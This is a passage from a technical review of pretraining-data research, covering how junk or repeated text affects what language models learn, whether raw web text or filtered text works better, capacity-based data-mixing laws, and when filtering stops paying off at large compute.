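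Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, compared tagging documents with filtering them. They used a small language model to label each page by source, type of content (including "reference" and "data") and how long its information would stay valid. They then continued training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens. It averaged 53.5 on ten tests when trained on tagged text, 51.6 on the same text untagged, and 52.4 on text from only the better half of the documents. Tagging all the text therefore worked slightly better than discarding the weaker half, but the model had scored 52.4 before this extra training, so tagging raised its score by only about one point.

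On real text, tags have saved roughly 30% to 40% of training tokens at best, whereas the special token increased useful capacity tenfold at 100 exposures. Tags may help less on real pages because the pages' style and layout already give clues about their source. The web studies also use a different measure, mostly average scores on tests of common knowledge and reasoning, which would barely change even if the number of rare facts a model stored changed a lot.

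### How far the result applies to web corpora

A junk share of 87.5% is far higher than a filtered corpus should contain. It is close to the share of raw Common Crawl that the RefinedWeb rules reject, but much of that rejected text is menus, spam or repetition rather than new facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested no smaller share, so their results do not show how much harm the same junk would do at 5% or 20% of the corpus.

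The shared format probably makes the experiment close to a worst case. A table of flange dimensions looks very different from a biography, and the results with the special token showed how much a visible difference helps. A closer match to the experiment would be entries on people users ask about, surrounded by entries on thousands of minor officials.

Model size is another limit, since the capacity measurements used models of at most about half a billion parameters. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defends the use of small models, citing evidence that those trained on synthetic biographies store and use facts much as large ones do. Junk may still harm large models less than the biography experiment suggests. When Huang and colleagues added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the rare and complex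 tasks, and tasks interfered with each other less in those models.

The size of the effect may also depend on details of the text. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025), a later paper in the same series, reuses the biography test to compare model designs but leaves out the junk, explaining that rare data introduces random effects that can depend heavily on how the rare samples are formatted. The factor of 20 is therefore better read as evidence that such junk can do severe harm than as an estimate for other corpora.

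In this experiment, "useful" means only "repeated". Allen-Zhu and Li guess that the capital of the United States might appear a million times in one pass over Common Crawl, so a model would learn it despite the junk. The facts most at risk are those with perhaps a hundred mentions. Removing facts that appear only once should help a model learn these, but it would also prevent the model from learning anything from the only page on a rare disease or an old machine.

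## Dense biographies as a small share of web text

The junk in the previous section made up seven eighths of the training text. In a real corpus, dense reference text is more often a small share, mixed with ordinary web pages. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this case by mixing invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the training tokens, the models learned almost none of them, even after training on them thousands of times. Above that share, recall rose steeply.

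### Recall at different shares

The biographies followed the design of Allen-Zhu and Li, with five random attributes per person. Gu and colleagues mixed them with FineWeb-Edu or with the Pile, an older collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They trained models with the open Pythia architecture, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only the exact answer, which random guessing would get right 0.44% of the time.

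These are the results for models with 70 million parameters after 32 billion tokens, with biographies of 320,000 people and three runs per setting:

| Biographies' share of tokens | Readings of each biography (approximate) | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

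In runs of equal length, a higher share also means that the model reads each biography more times, so the table cannot show which of the two matters. Another set of runs varied the share but kept the number of readings at about 400, by training for 64, 32 or 16 billion tokens. Recall was 0.5% at a 20% share, 39.7% at 40% and 87.1% at 80%. When the team extended a 20% run to 512 billion tokens, recall was still near zero after about 3,000 readings of each biography.

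Larger models behaved similarly. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people, recall was no better than guessing at shares up to 30%, but reached 80% at a 40% share. Training four times as long at a 20% share, so that the model read each biography about 200 times, made no difference. Recall also jumped in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but those runs covered only 1 or 2 billion tokens and at most 20,000 people. At a fixed share, recall rose from near zero to above 60% once the model passed a critical size.

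The small models had enough capacity to store the facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model could hold about 140 million bits, and the facts about 320,000 people, including their names, come to roughly 17 million. The all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the jump, since the loss on held-out biographies jumped too. The pattern also held when the team changed the batch size fourfold and the learning rate sixteenfold.

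Models may still be able to learn biographies below the threshold, but the training required rises quickly as the biographies' share falls. The team fitted a power law to the number of steps that 70-million-parameter models needed to reach 40% recall at shares of 30% and above. At 25%, the models needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as this curve predicted.

### Where the next unit of capacity goes

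Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing training to the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of fixed size with the items worth most per unit of space. They assume that a fully trained model uses its limited capacity in the way that lowers average training loss most.

Let r be the biographies' share of the tokens, and p the chance that a token of biography text calls for one particular fact. If the model stores one more bit about that fact, its loss falls by one bit whenever the fact comes up. This bit of capacity therefore lowers the average loss on the whole mixture by

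r p

All the facts are equally common, so each bit is worth the same until the model has stored them all.

Web text is different because some of its patterns are far more common than others. The first bits of capacity go to grammar and frequent words and are worth a lot, while later bits go to rarer patterns. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A / M^α, as in standard scaling laws, the next bit spent on web text is worth

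(1 − r) α A / M^(α+1)

The packer starts with web text and turns to biographies only when the next bit of web text is worth less than r p. If it runs out of capacity before then, it stores no biographies at all. A dense source is therefore worth learning only if

r / (1 − r) > α A / (p M^(α+1))

For example, take a model that can store 25 million bits. Suppose its loss on web text is C + 4/√M bits per token, with M in millions of bits. At M = 25, another million bits would lower the loss on web text by about 2/25^1.5 = 0.016. Suppose also that the biographies contain 10 million bits of facts, and that knowing all of them would lower the loss on biographies by 0.5 bits per token, or 0.05 per million bits. Multiplying by each source's share gives the following values:

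| Biographies' share | Value of a million bits spent on biographies | Value of the next million bits of web text, with all capacity on web text | Capacity the biographies get | Facts learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0050 | 0.0144 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0128 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.0125 | 0.0120 | 0.7 million bits | 7% |
| 30% | 0.0150 | 0.0112 | 4.4 million bits | 44% |
| 40% | 0.0200 | 0.0096 | 9.7 million bits | 97% |

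The critical share is about 24%. At 20%, the model learns none of the biographies, although they would fit into less than half of its capacity. At 30%, it moves capacity to them until the next million bits of web text are also worth 0.015, which leaves 20.6 million bits for web text. Doubling the model's capacity lowers the critical share to about 10%, because a larger model has already learned the more valuable patterns in web text.

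The same reasoning fits the recovery in the experiment with one-off biographies. In the run with 200,000 useful people, each useful fact was about 70 times as common as each junk fact, so a model that used its capacity optimally would store the useful facts first. But this reasoning applies only to the end result of training, so it doesn't explain why useful facts were so slow to learn among one-off facts.

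### How well the formula predicts the threshold

The formula implies that the lowest frequency at which a model of size M learns a fact is proportional to 1 / M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies, some much more common than others, which made up 1% of the text. For each model size, they found the frequency at which recall fell below 80%. This threshold fell as 1 / M^1.152. The predicted exponent, based on how loss on FineWeb-Edu fell with model size, was 1.283. Doubling a model's size therefore divided the threshold by about 2.2, compared with a predicted 2.4.

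The formula does worse on the two main experiments. The 70-million-parameter model began to recall biographies when each one appeared about once every 110 to 130 million tokens, and the 410-million-parameter model when each appeared once every 320 to 430 million. The threshold frequency thus fell two- to fourfold, while the formula predicts a nearly tenfold fall. Short training may explain some of the gap, since the theory assumes a fully trained model and the larger model had been trained on each biography only about 75 times at the 30% share. The formula seems to predict the direction of the effect better than the critical share for a particular model.

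Some evidence also comes from released models. Gu and colleagues asked these models 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and used page views to estimate how often each fact appears on the web. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models reached 60% accuracy on less popular facts, and the minimum popularity needed for that accuracy fell roughly as a power law in model size.

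Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a smoother relationship. They asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic. Together, these two variables explained 60% of the variation in accuracy overall and 74% to 94% within a model family. This is compatible with a sharp threshold for each fact, because a topic contains both famous and obscure papers. These cross the threshold at different model sizes, so average accuracy rises gradually as models grow.

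### More recall from fewer biographies

If learning depends on how often each fact appears, discarding some of the biographies should help. In the numerical example, halving the number of facts while keeping their share of the text at 20% makes each remaining fact twice as common. A million bits used to store them is then worth 0.020, so the model learns all of the remaining facts, whereas it learned none when the set was complete.

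Gu and colleagues found a similar effect in a 410-million-parameter model when biographies made up 20% of the training data. Recall was 23.5% when the model was trained on a random quarter of the 1.28 million people and 37.5% with a random half, but it fell to 1.2% with 62.5% of the people and 0.4% with all of them. These scores appear to count all 1.28 million people, in which case the model trained on a quarter of them could recall nearly all the biographies in its training data.

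Stating facts more briefly also makes them more frequent per token. The team continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter model on data in which 10% of the text came from the opening paragraphs of 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies and ten paraphrases of each. They then added short records containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, keeping the total share at 10%. When the records amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned about four times as many birth dates. At 30%, it learned about 20 times as many. A compact table may therefore be easier to learn from than prose containing the same facts, if the facts recur often enough.

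### Effects on general ability

The team also measured loss on held-out web text and average accuracy on five standard tests of language understanding and common knowledge. For the 410-million-parameter models, all trained for 32 billion tokens, training without biographies gave a loss of 2.667 and an average accuracy of 57.35%.

| People in the biographies | Share | Recall | Change in web loss | Change in average score |
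| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.28 million | 10% | 0.4% | +0.001 | −0.58 |
| 1.28 million | 20% | 0.4% | +0.001 | −0.58 |
| 1.28 million | 30% | 0.5% | +0.054 | −2.09 |
| 320,000 | 20% | 23.5% | +0.019 | −0.90 |
| 640,000 | 20% | 37.5% | +0.021 | −1.02 |
| 800,000 | 20% | 1.2% | +0.021 | −1.34 |

The rows for 20% support the knapsack account only in part. In most of them, the loss on web text hardly changes when the model ignores the biographies and rises by about 0.02 when it learns them. But the model trained on 800,000 people learned almost none of the biographies, and its loss also rose, by 0.021.

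Displacement explains most of these numbers better. For a model of this size and training length, the two versions of the scaling formula predict that removing 20% of the web text raises the loss by 0.025 to 0.030, and that removing 30% raises it by 0.042 to 0.049. The increases of about 0.02 and 0.054 are close to these predictions. The two increases of 0.001 are surprisingly small, and it is hard to say why with one run per setting. The capacity taken by the biographies would be difficult to detect. At 2 bits per parameter, storing facts about 320,000 people takes about 9 million parameters, and removing that many from a 410-million-parameter model should raise its loss by only about 0.003.

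The fall in test scores at 10% and 20% came entirely from LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, where accuracy fell by almost four points. The average over the other four tests rose slightly.

In the continued-pretraining runs with Wikipedia biographies, average scores fell 1.6 to 2.1 points below those of the model before the extra training. Some of this drop may come from resuming training, regardless of the data used.

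### What this suggests about off-topic reference text

If the knapsack account is right, a small amount of off-topic reference text should do little harm to a model's knowledge of other facts. A pump manual that appears once in a trillion tokens is far below any threshold in these experiments, so the model should use its capacity for more common information instead of learning the manual's part numbers. The only loss would be the training steps used on the manual.

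This is an inference, because Gu and colleagues measured recall of the biographies. They did not test whether adding biographies made a model forget other facts, or how much capacity it used on biographies it failed to recall. A model that recalls none of the facts may still have learned the sentence templates. The slower learning among one-off facts also suggests that text can do harm even if the model doesn't store it.

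The critical shares of 25% to 40% do not carry over to other sources because they depend on how many facts a source contains and how often each one recurs. In the experiment where biographies made up only 1% of the text, models still learned the most common ones. Similarly, if many websites carry the same manual, its part numbers may become common enough for a model to store. A larger model has a lower frequency threshold, so it will store more of this material, but it also has more room for it.

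Real reference works are more varied than these biographies, and Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be less visible when a source mixes simple facts with complex content. They did find jumps for one skill in a varied source, a collection of mathematical web text. They replaced its pages about slopes with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. As the collection's share of the training text grew, models went abruptly from failing at the calculation to doing it fairly well, including on problems they had not seen.

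### Mixing laws based on competition for capacity

Two studies from 2026 turn the idea of limited capacity into formulas for choosing a data mixture. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, assume that all sources share basic skills, such as grammar, and that each also has its own specialised skills, a few common and many rare. A model of capacity N learns x_i skills from source i, choosing these numbers to minimise

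Σ h_i c_i / x_i^(b_i), with Σ x_i limited by N

Here h_i is the source's share, c_i describes how much its unlearned skills add to the loss, and b_i describes how quickly that amount falls. Raising one source's share takes capacity from the others, so the loss on each source depends on the whole mixture. Each source, unlike the biographies, has some skills that are much more common than others, so the model usually learns a few of them even at a small share, and the loss changes smoothly.

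Dai and Zheng add a second term, A_i / (D h_i)^(a_i), for skills that the model has the capacity to learn but that appear too rarely in D training tokens. This term shifts the best mixture towards sources that are harder to learn. They add it because capacity alone implies that developers should always train on the same mixture they want the model to do well on, which experiments contradict.

Both versions of the formula were fitted to an existing set of 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens from a different mixture of 17 sources in the Pile. On mixtures left out of the fit, the average error in predicted loss was 2.06% with the capacity term alone and 1.53% with both terms. The best earlier formula had an error of 2.21% and used 595 adjustable numbers, compared with 51 for the capacity term alone and 85 for both terms. The capacity term therefore predicts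 about as well as the earlier formula with far fewer numbers, and adding the second term accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy.

The full version also predicts that the best mixture changes with scale. Dai and Zheng fitted it to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 700 million, trained on twice as many tokens. This mixture gave a lower loss than the one the formula predicted to be best for the smaller scale. In a second test, they fitted the formula to models with 122 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for one with 1 billion. The loss from this mixture matched the loss from one chosen with an earlier formula using results from billion-parameter models.

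Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, start from the same allocation problem and arrive at a formula called CAMEL:

L = C + Σ K_i / (s_i^(α_i) M^(β_i))

M is model size, s_i is the share of one underlying type of content, and the other letters are fitted constants. In CAMEL, the effect of a source's share on the loss depends on model size, whereas in many earlier formulas model size and mixture affect the loss separately.

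The evidence for this came from models of three sizes trained on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The loss on mathematics fell 2.4 times as much from the small model to the large one as from the small model to the medium one. The loss on knowledge fell 4.3 times as much. These ratios should have been close if every model divided its capacity in the same proportions and both subjects followed similar scaling curves. The larger models therefore seem to have used a larger share of their capacity for knowledge.

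Li and colleagues fitted CAMEL to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest had 7 billion parameters, with 150 million active. They then used the formula to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, with 1.2 billion active. This model averaged 0.532 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.526 for the best rival formula and 0.496 for a mixture designed by hand. The lead over the rival formula is small, but CAMEL also came first when the team optimised for mathematics, code or knowledge separately. The formula predicts that the best share of knowledge data rises with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fall. Developers who test a reference source only on a small model could therefore underestimate its value to a large one.

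### Thresholds without a shortage of capacity

Capacity may not be the only cause of these thresholds. The knapsack account covers how often a fact appears overall, but not when it appears. Huang and colleagues inserted examples of a new task into pretraining text and found that models learned it less well from a batch of 100 examples every 100 steps than from one example every step, although the average rate was the same. This suggests that models forget between appearances, which could happen even with spare capacity.

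In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) proposes that a skill forms only if training pushes towards it more strongly than other text pushes away. In experiments with 70-million-parameter Pythia models, Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text to teach a copying skill. The skill did not form in any of 12 runs where these passages made up 26% or less of the mix, but it formed in four of five runs at 28%. At 20%, training on eight times as many tokens per step did not help.

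Dong also varied the surrounding text in much smaller models. Diluting the useful examples with random tokens did not delay learning, and diluting them with examples of a single skill that the model soon mastered delayed it little. The useful examples had to make up a minimum share of the data only when the filler consisted of 24 different skills, which always left the model something more to learn. This agrees with the small effect of random tokens in the GPT-2 experiments and suggests that fluent, varied text interferes with learning more than gibberish does.

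The similarity between Dong's 27% and the threshold for biographies is probably a coincidence, since the latter changes with the number of people. Dong's minimum share also fell only from 27% to about 17% as model size rose from 70 to 410 million parameters, much more slowly than the knapsack formula predicts for facts. Both accounts could be right for what was measured, because copying is a single skill while the biographies contain hundreds of thousands of separate facts.

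## Unfiltered Common Crawl with extra junk added

If models use their limited capacity for the most valuable patterns first, unrelated text should harm larger models less. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this by training models for many epochs on raw samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the raw text, and they also tolerated large amounts of extra junk.

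### Raw text against five filters

The main experiment used a sample of 670 million tokens and five filtered versions of it, from loose to strict. The models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The team tuned the learning rate for each model size and also tuned weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so limits memorisation. Training length varied in powers of two, and some runs passed 100 epochs.

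Filtering leaves less text, so a model trained for the same number of steps sees each page more often. One pass over the raw sample takes as long as about eight passes over what the RefinedWeb rules leave, or nearly 50 over what the stricter DCLM-Baseline filter leaves. Models do better on the filtered versions in short runs because they learn more from the average token. As training continues, they have little left to learn from the filtered text and begin to memorise it, while the raw text still contains pages they can learn from.

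The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of doing better on raw text than on the more loosely filtered versions, however long it trained. At 80 million parameters, raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the 670-million-token sample but not on a 10-billion-token sample. At 330 million parameters and above, raw text eventually beat all five filtered versions.

The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore increased its dataset to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. Models trained on the raw sample and the looser versions still did better when they were large enough and trained for long enough. Scores on three tests of everyday and school-level knowledge followed roughly the same trends as the loss, but were much noisier.

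With larger samples, raw text took longer to win. These are the approximate crossing points against RefinedWeb for the 1-billion-parameter model, with compute worked out at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

| Raw sample | Passes over raw text before it wins | Passes over the RefinedWeb version in the same time | Compute at the crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 8 | 4 × 10^18 operations |
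| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 23 | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 77 | 6 × 10^20 |

A sample 15 times larger thus needed about 150 times as much compute. Larger models needed fewer passes. The advantage of raw text therefore depends on how much compute a developer has relative to the available text. A large compute budget is not enough if the developer also has plenty of good text.

### Random strings and shuffled pages

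Mohri and colleagues then made the 670-million-token sample worse on purpose by adding either strings of random letters or web pages with the words in random order. At most, the shuffled pages were eight times the size of the original sample, which left a ninth of the training text in its normal order.

The added junk made small models worse. Larger models trained with random strings matched models trained on the plain sample, and those trained with shuffled pages could outperform them.

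The gain has two plausible explanations. Shuffled pages still contain information about which words tend to occur together, which helps a model predict normal text. The extra text may also slow memorisation, because the model returns to each normal page less often. Mohri and colleagues do not establish how much of the benefit of poor text comes from each. The contrast with random strings favours the first explanation, since random strings also space out the normal pages but carry no information about which words occur together. This evidence is not decisive, because a model can recognise random strings within a few tokens and may treat them almost as a separate task.

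The largest share of shuffled text was close to the share of junk in the biography experiment, seven eighths, where useful capacity fell by a factor of up to 20. The two results are compatible. Shuffled text looks different from normal text after a few words, whereas the junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones. Mohri and colleagues also used a different measure, the average loss over all tokens, which could change little even if a model forgot many rare facts.

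As noted earlier, the gain from shuffled pages disappeared on the first token of a document. A perfect learner shows why this hardly affects the average. Let p be the probability of a whole normal document under a model of normal text, and λ the share of documents that are shuffled. The learner trained on the mixture gives the document a probability of at least (1 − λ) p, so its total loss over the document rises by at most

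−ln(1 − λ)

This limit is ln 3 (1.10) with two shuffled documents for every normal one, and ln 9 (2.20) with eight. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, that adds at most about 0.001 or 0.002 to the average loss per token. Nearly all of the added loss occurs at the start, before there is enough context to identify the kind of document. Mohri and colleagues do not expect larger models to avoid it, but consider it minor because most uses, other than very short prompts, supply more than a few tokens of context.

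### Two tasks in one small model

To show what happens when capacity is limited, Mohri and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, which multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of limited rank. The rank r is the number of independent channels through which information can pass from input to output. The model has to learn several tasks at once, and no two tasks use the same part of the input. Proposition 7.1 gives the lowest average squared error such a model can reach:

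σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ + noise

Each σ² is the error from leaving out one independent pattern, ordered from most to least important, and ρ is the number of patterns in all the tasks combined. The noise is the part of the answers that nothing can predict. If r is at least ρ, the only remaining error is the noise.

Two tasks are enough to see how this works. Suppose that inputs and answers are pairs of numbers, half the examples come from recipes, and half come from flange tables:

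| Source | Input | Right answer | Best answer with rank 2 | Best answer with rank 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Flange tables | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) |

With rank 2, the model answers both correctly, and the tables do not affect the recipes. With rank 1, it has to reduce every input to a single number and multiply that number by one fixed pair. Its best compromise is to give the same answer to both, with a squared error of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2 on each. The same rank-1 model would have answered the recipes perfectly if trained on them alone. The tables therefore harm the recipes only because the model lacks the capacity to fit both, although the two tasks have no inputs in common.

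The harm depends on the mixing ratio. If flange tables made up 1% of the examples instead of half, the best rank-1 model would barely fit them, and its error on recipes would be about 0.00002. This agrees with the knapsack account, in which a small model allocates no capacity to a rare source.

Mohri and colleagues add that, with unlimited data, gradient-based training reliably finds the best solution to this problem. They suggest that a large language model may similarly process poor text with components that do not interact with the ones it uses for good text. The raw-text results are consistent with that idea, but nobody looked inside the models to check. Real sources also share words and grammar, so a language model cannot separate them as cleanly as the two inputs in the table are separated.

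### How much a filter can gain by removing false text

No amount of room helps with false text. The paper's condition for when a filter helps comes from a formula that also gives the size of the benefit. The formula assumes that a large, well-trained model predicts each answer in proportion to how often that answer follows similar inputs in the training data. Let P be the share of right answers among those similar examples. If a filter keeps a fraction w of the wrong answers and a fraction c of the right ones, the loss falls by

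−ln[P + (1 − P) w / c]

If P = 0.9, as in the earlier example with Paris and Copenhagen, the loss is 0.105. A filter that keeps 5% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones lowers the loss by 0.078. A filter that keeps 4% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones raises it by 0.095. A strict filter that selects for polished prose could easily raise the loss in this way on a topic where the accurate pages are plain tables.

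The formula also implies a limit on how much any filter can lower the loss. In the earlier check of exam topics, Mohri and colleagues found an average of 2.67 supporting and 0.17 refuting pages per question in college biology, and 2.80 and 0.23 in medical genetics. If every such page counts equally, even a perfect filter would lower the loss in these subjects by no more than 0.08. Mohri and colleagues still expect that a model trained on everything will, in rare cases, learn something false.

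### When would filtering the whole crawl stop paying?

To estimate this, Mohri and colleagues extrapolated the crossing points with RefinedWeb to a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens. They did so in two ways:

- The first fixes the length of training at 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from the recent model DeepSeek V4. For each model size, this sets the compute, and the measured crossings then give the sample size at which raw and filtered text are level.
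- The second fixes the number of passes over the raw text at four, a common limit for repeating data without much loss.

Both trends were close to straight lines on logarithmic scales, and both extrapolate to a crossing near 10^30 operations for the full crawl. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Compute is proportional to model size times tokens, so if model size and tokens must both grow in proportion to the crawl, compute grows with the square of the crawl's size. The full crawl is 24,000 times the size of the 10-billion-token sample, and multiplying the compute at the sample's crossing by 24,000² gives about 3.5 × 10^29 operations.

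The two methods give matching compute estimates but imply very different training runs. At 10^30 operations, using 600 tokens per parameter means training a model with about 17 trillion parameters on the whole crawl about 42 times, while making four passes over the crawl means training a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

Mohri and colleagues compare their forecast with about 5 × 10^26 operations for the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4. In December 2026, Our World in Data, using data from the research institute Epoch AI, reported a new highest estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The forecast is about 1,060 times that estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would reach the forecast around the start of 2031.

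It could well take longer. The new record is less than twice the old one, although about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of runs of 10^29 operations by 2030, which is still ten times too small. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* also includes fine-tuning in training compute, whereas the 10^30 refers to pretraining alone. Not every leading model is near the record, either. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations.

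The extrapolation is a larger source of doubt. Each run used one machine with eight H200 chips for at most two or three days, which allows about 2 × 10^21 operations even at full speed. The forecast extends to 500 million times that much compute. Some of the crossings were extrapolated from shorter runs, and in *Ambiguous Fits*, curves that fit equally well gave widely different compute estimates far beyond the data. The figure also applies only to RefinedWeb, and a filter that discards less of the useful text would stay ahead for longer.

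### The case for filtering at today's budgets

Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important where compute is the bottleneck. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the benefit of better data in that situation. They trained small models using combinations of the public model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Filtering accounts for only part of the 12-fold reduction, because the later collections also drew on broader crawls and better text extraction.

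This budget is larger than the 4 × 10^18 operations at which raw text overtook RefinedWeb in the 670-million-token experiment. The results differ because Patel and Han could draw on whole text collections, so their models never ran short of good pages. *TBDFiltering* (2026) also found that filtering helped, at a larger scale. Its Gemma 3 models, trained on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets, did significantly better on eight tasks with filtered text than with a random sample of the same size.

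The main practical question is therefore how many times a developer can reuse filtered text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered set could beat a single pass over a set ten times larger that contained it. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained models with 80 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens, with the mix ranging from entirely raw to entirely filtered by DCLM-Baseline. For the same number of passes, more filtered text always gave a lower loss. But one pass over raw text beat 32 passes over filtered text, and they think an intermediate filter would probably beat both.

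Current training runs could reach these limits. If DCLM-Baseline keeps about 2% of a 240-trillion-token crawl, it leaves about 5 trillion tokens, and fewer after deduplication. Ten passes would supply at most 50 trillion. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens each. While training the larger one, its developers found that a strict filtering pipeline made them repeat the best text too often, so they switched to a looser one. Strict filters may stop being the best choice long before 10^30 operations, even if some filtering still helps.

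### Better ways to repeat filtered text

Filtered text might also have compared better with raw text under a different training method. Mohri and colleagues used batches of 524,288 tokens throughout, so one pass over the 14 million tokens left by the strictest filter took only about 27 steps. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated text needs smaller batches than usual. In the same paper, packing the documents differently on each pass and limiting the size of the model's token representations also made more repetitions worthwhile.

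*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* gives an idea of the possible gain. Its 150-million-parameter model trained on 75 million tokens of RefinedWeb, close to the roughly 87 million in the main experiment's RefinedWeb version. Ordinary training reached its lowest loss, 4.015, on the 16th pass, after which the loss rose. The best combination of changes lowered the minimum to 3.805 by replacing a few tokens at random, reversing some sequences and sometimes training the model to predict a later token instead of the next one.

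An improvement of 0.21 could delay the point at which raw text performs better, or remove it in some settings. The same changes might help raw text too, though probably less, because training repeats it less often. No one has yet rerun the comparison with the best method for each version.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mohri and colleagues trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and warn that mixture-of-experts models may need more careful data selection. Jha and colleagues tested mixture-of-experts models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters and up to 8.5 billion in total. These models' performance began to suffer after four repetitions of the data, compared with eight for dense models. They did better than dense models on fresh text, but worse by 32 repetitions.

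This makes heavy reuse of a small filtered set less attractive, but it also counts against raw text, which needed about ten passes to win in the largest of the 1-billion-parameter comparisons. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, reduced the damage from repetition. At a high enough dropout rate, the mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions. No method fully matched training on fresh text.

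Unrelated fresh text sometimes helped as well. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated academic papers with web pages that appeared only once in training, the loss on academic text rose less if web pages made up more of the mix. Web pages did not have this effect when the repeated text was computer code. They suggest that the fresh text has to resemble the repeated text, which would limit how much a parts catalogue could help a model trained repeatedly on medical papers.

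### Looser and more selective filters

Before this experiment, Gao (2021) found in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that aggressively filtering sources like Common Crawl could make a GPT-like model worse on many tasks. Gao suspected that a strict enough filter selects text that scores well on the filter rather than text that is useful.

More recently, *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that quality filtering of Common Crawl left models persistently worse at predicting code. Combining filtered web text with code chosen for its diversity gave the best overall results, so adding a separate source can partly offset this loss. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) re-examined web pages that a standard quality score had set aside. Selecting them by one more property, timeliness, made the middle tier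 more useful for reasoning and coding than the top tier without that selection. Both results support the claim that discarded text has value, but the papers argue for better selection.

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that a filter can keep much more text without lowering quality. A language model reads the raw HTML of each page, follows a written description of useful training data, and either turns the page into clean text or discards it. This produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM pipeline did from the same part of Common Crawl. Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters trained on these tokens had up to 12.9% lower loss per byte of text than models trained on data from two established pipelines. The method improves both extraction and selection, so the gain does not come from filtering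 alone. The comparison included no unfiltered text, so it doesn't show whether models trained on raw text would eventually do as well.

Developers have not settled on one approach. The 20-billion-parameter model in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) was trained on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, repeated four times, because its developers had found this more effective than one pass over a larger, lower-quality collection. The open project Marin keeps lower-quality documents but controls how often they appear. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, explains that much of the text a model processes in use will also be messy. Marin sorts its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, and used just over 1,000 small training runs to estimate how often to sample each group. The capacity-based mixing laws suggest that small runs may underestimate the value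 of the lower-quality groups.

The crawl that Mohri and colleagues used predates 2023 and probably contains little AI-written text. They expect later crawls to contain more and do not know whether it will do harm. Generated text did less harm than random tokens in the GPT-2 experiments, but it made up only a tenth of the training text and came from one small model. A crawl in which many pages repeat the same generated errors would be more like false text, which a larger model cannot learn to ignore.

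## Unrelated documents packed into one training sequence

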